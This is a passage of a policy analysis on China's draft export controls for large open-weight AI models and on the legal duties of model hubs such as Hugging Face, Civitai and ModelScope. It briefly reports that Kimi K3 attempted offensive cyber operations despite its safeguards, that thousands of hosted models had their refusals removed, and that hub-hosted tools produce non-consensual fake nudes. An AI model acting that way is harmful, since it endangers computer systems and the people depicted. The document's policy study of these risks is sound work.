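China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies has two parts. Exporters may not send technologies in the first part abroad, and they need a licence for those in the longer second part, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The 2020 revision added several AI technologies, including recommendation algorithms and interfaces designed to interpret user intent. An official could try to apply the interface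 entry to a language model, but the entry's examples, such as speech recognition and voice activation, suggest a narrower scope.

### Uploading to a foreign hub

Most Chinese AI laboratories publish weights, and Hugging Face hosts many of them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models on the site derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

If a laboratory in Hangzhou uploads new weights to Hugging Face, it sends the file out of China and provides it to an American company and to any foreigner who wants a copy. The upload therefore fits both parts of the definition in the Export Control Law. Uploading to ModelScope, a Chinese hub, would make little difference. The first copy might stay in China, but foreigners could still download the weights, and the law also covers Chinese organisations that provide items to foreigners.

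The catalogue's definition is more open to argument. The laboratory could argue that a free upload for strangers is not trade, investment or cooperation. But the 2001 regulations include "other" kinds of technology transfer, and the Commerce Ministry said in October 2026 that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The ministry also lists open-sourcing among the exports that would get easier treatment, so it evidently regards a free upload as an export.

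Sending the weights to a subsidiary in Singapore first would not avoid the rules. When the 2020 revision threatened to complicate a sale of TikTok, the trade scholar Cui Fan said the revision covered transfers abroad even within one company (Taipei Times, 2020). If the subsidiary trains the model itself on servers outside China, the weights are never in China and so are not exported from it. However, an engineer in Hangzhou who sends restricted know-how to Singapore may still be exporting that know-how.

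The ordinary licensing procedure for restricted technology is badly suited to a public release. The exporter first asks for permission in principle, which can take 30 working days. It then negotiates and signs a contract, which the authorities have another 15 working days to review. A developer that publishes weights has no counterparty to negotiate with and no contract except the open licence.

### From a court roundtable to Kimi K3

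Until the summer of 2026, the public debate about controls on open weights was mostly among lawyers and scholars. At a roundtable held in May by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers would file basic and general-purpose open-source technology with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within a strictly controlled scope.

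Cheung and Wang describe similar proposals from other Chinese scholars. Huang Li, whose research had support from a major state fund, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, such as those that could help someone work out how to make a biological or chemical weapon. Gu Lingyun of Peking University, who also spoke at the court's roundtable, worried that neither developers nor regulators can track weights after their release, but also called open weights digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. A government office that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access.

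None of these proposals was law, and the roundtable issued no ruling. The Commerce Ministry's involvement was more significant. Reuters reported on 7 July that the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the discussions covered unreleased models too. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, says the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

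Events later that month seemed to suggest the opposite. On 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that ranked first in a well-known ranking for web-interface coding. The next day, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, openness and sharing. On 27 July, Moonshot uploaded the full weights to Hugging Face, a day ahead of schedule.

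The speech was less of an endorsement of open weights than many people thought, as Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Xi's second point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and the Chinese phrase for "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 plan, from before large language models. The release of Kimi K3 is better evidence of the government's position, because the government could have stopped it by legal or other means and did not.

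### The October draft

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 (2026), a draft revision of the technology catalogue. It proposes 40 new entries, 23 of them on AI. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an analysis of the draft and its annex by the AI news site Token Runner, found no final catalogue as of 28 October.

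The annex would restrict a large model if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute threshold is the same as in the abandoned American rule on weights, but the size threshold will probably matter more for Chinese models. For example, training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, using 50 billion parameters for each token, takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the draft would still restrict the model because of its size.

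The third test would cover small but very capable models. Under it, the same file could need a licence in March but not in June, if newer models had pushed it out of the top ten. Companies will want to know which evaluations count, and whether three versions of one model take up three places in the ranking.

Other entries depend on the data a model is trained on or what the technology is used for. The draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service, and restrict exports of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. The 2021 Data Security Law defines core data as data that bears on national security, the economy's lifelines and other major public interests. Both entries apply whatever the model's size, according to Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft would also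 prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

The Commerce Ministry's answers to journalists, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), dealt more with what would remain unrestricted than with what would be restricted. The table applies those answers to a new model with 2.5 trillion parameters that used no core or important data.

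| What the Chinese developer does | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access abroad through an API, an app or a website | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Export; automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export; automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export; ordinary licence |
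| Later gives someone abroad a copy of the weights it has already published | Outside the controls |

The ministry's position on hosted access is the opposite of the one in the American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, even though those weights do cross the border.

### Does the first upload need a licence?

The Chinese draft is clearer than British or American rules on whether the exemption for public material covers a first upload. Announcement No. 48 excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing, academic papers or similar means. The ministry separately lists the open-sourcing of AI technology among the exports that would get automatic licences and other easier treatment. This suggests that the exemption does not cover a first upload, since an exempt upload would not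 need a licence.

Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, but its weights have been public since July, so the exclusion should cover them. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report in a Chinese business magazine, also distinguishes models that companies have already open-sourced from those they open-source in future. A successor of similar size would need a licence.

The ministry says automatic licensing would let exporters proceed almost as soon as they report. In practice this would resemble the American notice rule for encryption code, except that a Chinese developer would need the licence before uploading, so officials would have a chance to object. The ministry has not said how long a licence would take or on what grounds it could refuse one.

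Automatic licences would not help a developer whose model was trained on core data, because the catalogue bans the export of prohibited technology and no licence is available for it.

A company in Shenzhen might fine-tune Kimi K3, whose weights are public, and send the result privately to a bank in Malaysia. It would appear to need an ordinary licence, because the new weights are not public and the model still has 2.8 trillion parameters. It could get an automatic licence by publishing the new weights instead. The American Diffusion Rule also treated publishing altered weights more leniently than sending them privately.

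It is also unclear how open a release has to be. Webster reports that Moonshot seeks a share of revenue from outside companies that host its model, and that Alibaba has done the same with its Qwen 3.8 "Max" models. A licence with that condition is not open-source in the usual sense. Chinese officials and media often apply *kaiyuan*, the word for open source, to any model with downloadable weights, and under that definition the licence terms would not matter. But if the final catalogue defined *kaiyuan* strictly, some of the best-known Chinese releases might lose the automatic licence. For models already published, a developer could still argue that anyone can get the weights, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of public.

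### The registration duty

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register on a Commerce Ministry website before they export any of the 40 technologies. This duty covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. It applies when an exporter transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or passes ownership or control of the technology to a foreign party. The ministry can also require registration in other cases. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is covered.

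An open release fits the second situation on this list, because a licence such as Apache gives permission to people everywhere, including abroad. The list does not mention open releases by name, but developers seem to have accepted this reading. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The next day, according to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

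The registration form was plainly designed for a sale. The exporter must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. A developer of free weights can enter a price of zero but cannot name millions of future downloaders. Nor can it make a separate entry for each recipient, as the announcement generally requires. Registering each release once is the only workable approach, and the ministry presumably accepted something like it from DeepSeek and MiniMax.

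Registration is not a licence, although *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) makes it sound like an approval. The ministry says the main purpose of registration is to learn about demand for exports and guard against risks. It also gives officials advance notice of a release, which they could use to intervene informally. The draft did not stop open releases, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were available for download by 22 October, according to *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026).

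### Are tighter limits coming?

Cheung and Wang argued in August that Beijing was moving towards a tiered system in which basic models could be released freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models could be used only in China. The October draft partly supports their argument. It sorts AI technology much as Chen Bing proposed but is more lenient on open releases.

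| Chen Bing's proposal, May 2026 | Draft catalogue, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Basic technology: filing with a regulator | Most AI technology: free to export |
| Frontier technology: export controls and a security assessment | Largest and most capable models: licence, automatic for open releases |
| Core technology: no open release, or only a very limited one | Models trained on core data and some other technology: export prohibited |

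In a later piece, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The case for that view rests mostly on what the government could do next. Once the revised catalogue is in force, every open release of a very large model will need a licence. Officials could then stop such releases without a new law, just by ending the automatic treatment or moving an entry from the restricted part of the catalogue to the prohibited part.

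Yuyuan Tantian denies that China is closing the door and says that companies can keep selling their AI as before. It also quotes lawyers who joined discussions of an earlier draft and found that the ministries had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) likewise expect no harm to international exchange. Both outlets are state media, so their reassurance alone is weak evidence. The special treatment for open-sourcing is stronger evidence, because the ministry announced it publicly and could not drop it without explanation.

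Beijing also has strong reasons to keep models open. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. Free weights let outside developers improve Chinese models and let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to those models. Openness also helps China's diplomacy. In July, 29 countries became founding members of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Commerce Ministry has promised easier exports for joint projects among members.

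A serious incident could weaken these reasons. Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissidents would lead to a ban, since the government already watches online platforms closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese systems, or proof that a model can help create a dangerous pathogen, are more likely to change officials' minds. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, which Beijing has so far tolerated. Webster adds that Chinese officials may feel they have time, because the leading American models are roughly six months ahead and new dangers will probably appear in them first.

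Companies may also close their models without a government order. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in an Australian policy institute's *The Strategist*, cites a view that some laboratories will no longer be able to afford to train expensive models and give them away. The article predicts that China will keep some models open and close others, which fits both the draft and the companies' behaviour.

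People outside China who build on these models mainly risk losing access to future versions. A stricter catalogue could prevent Moonshot from publishing its next weights, but people who have already downloaded Kimi K3 would keep a working model. It is still sensible to keep a backup supplier and avoid products that work with only one family of models, as Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, a newsletter's summary of the position in July, advised.

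## What are model hubs responsible for?

In all four jurisdictions, a hub that only stores other people's weights usually counts as a host rather than a supplier. Its main duty is to act when it learns that a particular repository is illegal. It takes on more responsibility when it runs models for users. Legislators wrote most hosting rules with posts, pictures and videos in mind, so it is often unclear what would make a file of weights illegal.

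### What a hub does

Hugging Face, the largest hub, has more than 18 million users and 3 million models (Huang, 2026). *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the source of those figures, announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia also publishes its own models, and the same corporate group would be both provider and host of those.

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how model hubs have come to do more than store models. Hugging Face shows model pages, lists trending models, and lets uploaders require people's contact details before a download. It also runs small web apps called Spaces, where visitors can use a model without downloading it, and charges the apps' makers by the hour for faster hardware.

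Under EU law, these functions have different consequences:

| What the hub does | Who is responsible under the AI Act | Is the hub protected as a host? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores weights that a developer uploads | The developer | Yes, until it knows of something illegal |
| Lists and ranks models | The developer | Probably, unless it actively promotes a particular model |
| Applies an uploader's gate | The developer | Yes |
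| Runs a user's app on its own servers | Probably the app's maker | Uncertain |
| Offers its own chatbot built on someone else's weights | The hub, for the chatbot | No |

### Why the AI Act has no distributors of models

In the European Commission's view, whoever uploads a model to a hub remains its provider. A hub that stores only model weights also has no duties as a "distributor" under the AI Act. Article 3(7) defines a distributor as someone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI *system* available on the EU market, and the distributor's duties in Article 24, such as checking for the CE mark, apply only to high-risk systems.

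Gorwa and Veale, who wrote before the Act was final, thought hubs might count as distributors and warned that this would conflict with the EU's protection for hosts. The final Act reduces that risk, because Article 2(5) leaves the protection intact. The conflict could still arise if someone uploads a complete high-risk system, such as an app for screening job applicants. The hub's best argument is that the uploader supplies the app and the hub only stores it.

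Some hubs also sell fine-tuning tools, so it can be unclear who modified the model. The European Commission suggests in a footnote to its guidelines that control over the weights may be an important factor. A user who chooses the data, trains the model on the hub's machines and takes away the result is more naturally considered the modifier.

### Hosting under the Cyber Resilience Act

According to Recital 20 of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Recital 20*, the "sole act of hosting" products on open repositories does not count as making them available on the market. A host is a distributor only if it supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity.

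The 2023 draft in GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* (2023) limited this rule to free and open-source software, but the final recital covers any product with digital elements. If weights are software, a hub can rely on the recital for Llama 3.1 as well as for Mistral 7B. A hub that sold downloads and kept a share of the price would have a much weaker case.

A hub that became a distributor would have to check that products carried the CE mark. Under Article 20, in the copy published by Springlex, it would also have to warn the authorities and users if it learned that a manufacturer had closed down and could no longer meet its obligations. This duty would be useful for abandoned models, but it does not apply to ordinary hosts.

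A hub could also be an open-source steward, since recital 19 lists hosting as a way to support a project. Hugging Face may be the steward of its own software library, but it does little to keep each of the 3 million models it hosts viable.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) contains the EU's main rules for hosts. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content that users store if it doesn't know about the content, or if it acts quickly once it does. In damages claims, a host that knows of facts that make the illegality apparent is treated as knowing about the content. Under Article 8, authorities cannot require hosts to monitor everything they store.

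Anyone can send a host a notice under Article 16, stating exactly where the content is and why it is illegal. The notice gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If the host removes the file, it must tell the uploader why.

Notice and takedown works well for a stolen photograph on a model page but less well for weights. Suppose a novelist tells a hub that a model's provider never published a training summary. To decide whether the provider broke the AI Act, the hub would have to find out whether the model is general-purpose, whether the upload was commercial and when the model was placed on the market. Few hubs could answer those questions without a lawyer, so the notice probably would not remove the hub's protection from liability.

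The novelist would have a stronger claim if she showed that a simple prompt makes the model print a chapter of her book. Gorwa and Veale argue that the law should treat hosting text that is easily extracted from a model like hosting a compressed file. The Munich decisions on song lyrics support her claim, and the London judgment in *Getty* does not rule it out.

The DSA imposes stricter duties on platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission has designated Reddit and Roblox as such platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026). Hugging Face appears to be below the threshold, with 18 million users worldwide, but the DSA also counts people who view pages without an account. Gorwa and Veale point out that user numbers are a poor measure of a hub's influence, because a few developers can build a hub's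 models into apps that affect many other people.

Hosts can also lose protection by being too active. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace lost protection if it had helped sellers optimise or promote their offers. A hub can probably sort models automatically without losing protection, but one that runs a model and returns its output does more than store a file.

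Data protection law may be a greater risk for hubs. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), a case about a fake sexual advertisement that used a woman's photographs, the Court held that a marketplace could not rely on the hosting rules to avoid its own data protection duties. A model trained to imitate a named woman raises a similar concern, although a court would first have to decide whether its weights contain her personal data.

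### The UK and Civitai's withdrawal

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers "user-to-user services", which White & Case's *UK Online Safety Act* describes as those where users share content that other users may encounter. The Act defines content to include "data of any description", so it covers a public hub with enough British users. The hub must assess the risk of illegal content, reduce that risk and remove such content when it becomes aware of it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

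The Act's test for illegal content is narrower, because it refers to "words, images, speech or sounds". That wording covers a pornographic sample image on a model page but not a file of weights. The offence of supplying generators made for child abuse images applies directly to such files and has its own protection for hosts.

Since 25 July 2025, platforms that host pornography have also had to use highly effective age checks in the UK (Antoniou, 2025, *Implementation of age verification requirements under the Online Safety Act 2023*). Civitai, an American hub for image generators, blocked UK users at 11:59 pm on 24 July. It blamed biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff in a notice copied in a forum post titled *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*.

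The notice made the Act sound harsher than it is. Ofcom also accepts checks that use no biometrics, such as credit card checks, and personal criminal liability is limited to certain failures by senior managers. A small company could still reasonably decide that British users were not worth the cost.

Ofcom still keeps sites that have restricted UK access on a watchlist (Ofcom, 2025). Blocking also does little to keep the weights from UK users, who can reach Civitai through a virtual private network or find the same file on another hub.

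### Section 230 and American takedown rules

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A hub would argue that weights are information provided by the uploader. Someone injured by a model would answer that they are suing over a defective product, not over publishing.

In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a US federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon from a claim that it had sold a faulty headlamp. Amazon still won because the court found that another company was the seller. A hub that stores free weights looks even less like a seller than Amazon did.

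Section 230's protection is weakest when a hub runs the model, because the law does not cover information that a website helped to create, even in part. If a visitor uses a Space to make a fake nude, the visitor writes the prompt, the uploader supplies the app and the hub's computers produce the picture. The law is unsettled on whether that makes the hub a co-creator.

Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property. For copyright, hubs rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects hosts that remove material after a valid notice and ban repeat infringers. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the host restores the file unless the complainant sues.

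The Act's separate rules on tools for breaking copy protection can apply to software that contains no copied material. In 2020 the American record industry used them against youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. Gorwa and Veale recount that GitHub, a site for sharing code, removed the program, took legal advice and put it back. GitHub then set up a $1 million defence fund for developers, which few other hubs could afford to do.

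Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act of 2025 has required websites to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a notice from the victim. ASIS International notes that the Act also covers AI-generated images. Because model weights are not images, a woman could have a sample image removed while the model that produced it stayed online. In July 2026, Senator Hassan (2026) asked Hugging Face how people can report models and Spaces used to make such images of them.

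### Sanctions

A hub can also have duties because of who its users are. In July 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria to comply with US sanctions. Users there lost access to private repositories and paid services but could still use public repositories. In January 2021 GitHub announced it had obtained a Treasury licence to restore full service in Iran.

This precedent suggests that an American hub could leave public weights open to everyone but refuse to provide private repositories or rented computing power to developers in sanctioned countries. The protection for informational materials may cover the weights, but it does not obviously extend to the services a hub sells alongside them.

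Hubs may also remove more than the law requires. When the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash in August 2022, GitHub took down its code and suspended some of its developers' accounts. The Treasury explained in September that Americans could still publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it. If the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese AI laboratory, American hubs would probably remove its weights before checking whether the law required it.

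### ModelScope and the blocking of Hugging Face

Chinese law is stricter on hosts. Under the Cybersecurity Law, a site such as Alibaba's ModelScope must stop prohibited information posted by users from spreading, keep records and report it to the authorities. It must also verify the identity of people who publish there. Under the Civil Code, a platform that ignores a valid notice of infringement shares liability for any further harm.

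As elsewhere, these rules do not specify when a file of weights is itself prohibited. But a Chinese hub has more reason to be cautious because it needs regulators' permission to operate. If it also runs models for the public, it probably has a provider's duties under the Interim Measures.

Foreign hubs are outside this system, and China had blocked Hugging Face by late 2023. The company called the ban "regrettable", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Chinese developers still publish there, and their models account for 41% of the site's downloads, according to Stan's *Hugging Face CEO* (2026). The block mainly pushes users in China towards domestic hubs, which the authorities can supervise.

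### How hubs apply their own rules

Hubs make most removal decisions under their own rules, and Hugging Face began with very few. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a forum known for hateful content. Hugging Face's chief executive first offered to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the demonstration. Staff later blocked it completely, at a time when the company had no content policy that covered such a model.

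Its current policy bans, among other things, sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and code designed to gain unauthorised access to computers. Words like "designed" make the uploader's purpose matter. Gorwa and Veale think purpose is the easiest thing for a hub to judge, since the title and model card often reveal it. Predicting what people might do with a model, or finding out what they have done, takes far more work.

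Enforcement has been uneven. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, citing a ban on political use in the licence of the underlying software. 404 Media found similar models of Joe Biden still online. In 2021 GitHub received a Chinese request about similar Xi models and apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

A hub's responsibility is harder to settle for models without safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their refusals, about 0.2% of all its models. In October the company took down one advertised for "offensive cyber", but other models with similar descriptions stayed up. Banning all models without refusals would go too far, because a researcher may need one that answers every question. It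 is less clear why the company removed one model marketed for attacks and left the others.

### Counting deepfake models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, is the most careful count of harmful models. It first counted all the models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, which had been downloaded about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. About 80% used LoRA, a method that produces a small add-on file instead of a whole new model. Some uploaders needed only 20 photographs, and results were possible in 15 minutes, according to one tutorial.

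They then examined 15,349 versions of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and judged from each version's name and description whether it was meant to generate images of a real person.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Models of identifiable people | 197 | 1,884 |
| Share | 3.8% | 18.5% |

About 96% of the models of real people depicted women, though not all of these models were sexual. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they measured what uploaders advertised rather than what the models could do. They left out models with few downloads and would have missed any with disguised names.

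Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing a sample image that wasn't suggestive.

Civitai later banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still there more than a week later. The Oxford figures for Hugging Face date from December 2024, so they are probably too low for later periods.

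Spaces raise a more direct concern because the models run on the hub's own servers. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) investigated popular Spaces and set up others to see what people asked for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that seven of nine image-editing tools produced fake nudes without any trick to get around safeguards. These figures cover only image-editing tools, but the results are still hard to excuse because the hub could filter requests on its servers.

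### Who answers for copies?

Suppose a start-up in Madrid uploads a model under the Apache licence, a stranger copies it to a second hub, and the start-up deletes the original. The start-up is still the provider under the AI Act, and the stranger, who only copied the files, is not. The second hub must act if it learns that the copy is illegal. If the start-up has only changed its mind, the hub can leave the copy online, because the licence allowed the stranger to share it.

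The provider is harder to identify when someone anonymously uploads a company's secret weights. If the company already sells access to the model in the EU, it is the provider regardless of the leak. If it has never offered the model in the EU, there may be no provider, because the leaker did not develop the model and the developer did not supply it.

An American hub will usually remove a leaked file quickly after the company sends a copyright notice. Copyright may not protect weights, since no person writes them, but the leaker is unlikely to contest the removal because a counter-notice requires a name. Trade secret law fits a theft better. However, Congress provided in 2016 that the federal trade secrets statute does not count as intellectual property law under other federal statutes, so Section 230 probably protects the hub from such a claim.

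A hub can block further exact copies of a banned file by checking uploads against the file's digital fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so this method misses compressed or fine-tuned versions. EU law can allow such blocking, because the Court of Justice held in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019) that a national court may order a host to remove identical copies of illegal content, and equivalent ones if the host does not have to assess them independently.

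Some mirrors don't store files centrally. Sites such as Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* list links for BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file normally also send pieces of it to others. A court could order the site to remove a link, but the copies would remain on its users' computers. Those users may also become suppliers, probably without realising it.

### Should hubs be a point of control?

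Hubs are an obvious place for regulators to start because there are few of them, and they have offices, bank accounts and records of who uploaded what. A few users can also cause much of the trouble. One Civitai account had uploaded 975 of the models in the Oxford study, so closing it would have stopped a large source of new ones. Determined people can copy files elsewhere or remove a model's safeguards themselves, but many others will use only the models they can find with a simple search.

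The main argument against holding hubs responsible for the models they host is that a hub cannot tell what a model does by looking at the file. Testing each of 3 million models for ten minutes would take 500,000 hours of computing, or about six weeks on 500 machines. A company of Nvidia's size could afford that, but smaller hubs could not, and a ten-minute test would miss most dangerous abilities. A hub facing heavy fines would probably delete any doubtful model, including models that security researchers need. Users can also easily respond to a ban at one hub by going to another, as they did when they moved from Civitai to Hugging Face.

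These objections are strong against a duty to inspect every upload, but much weaker against a duty to act on specific complaints, block exact copies of files already removed and suspend people who repeatedly upload illegal models. The DSA already requires hubs to act on complaints, and requires larger platforms to suspend repeat offenders. Legislators could extend the American 48-hour rule from intimate images to models made to produce them, as long as uploaders had a quick way to appeal. Hubs should meet a higher standard for models they run themselves, because they keep control of those models.
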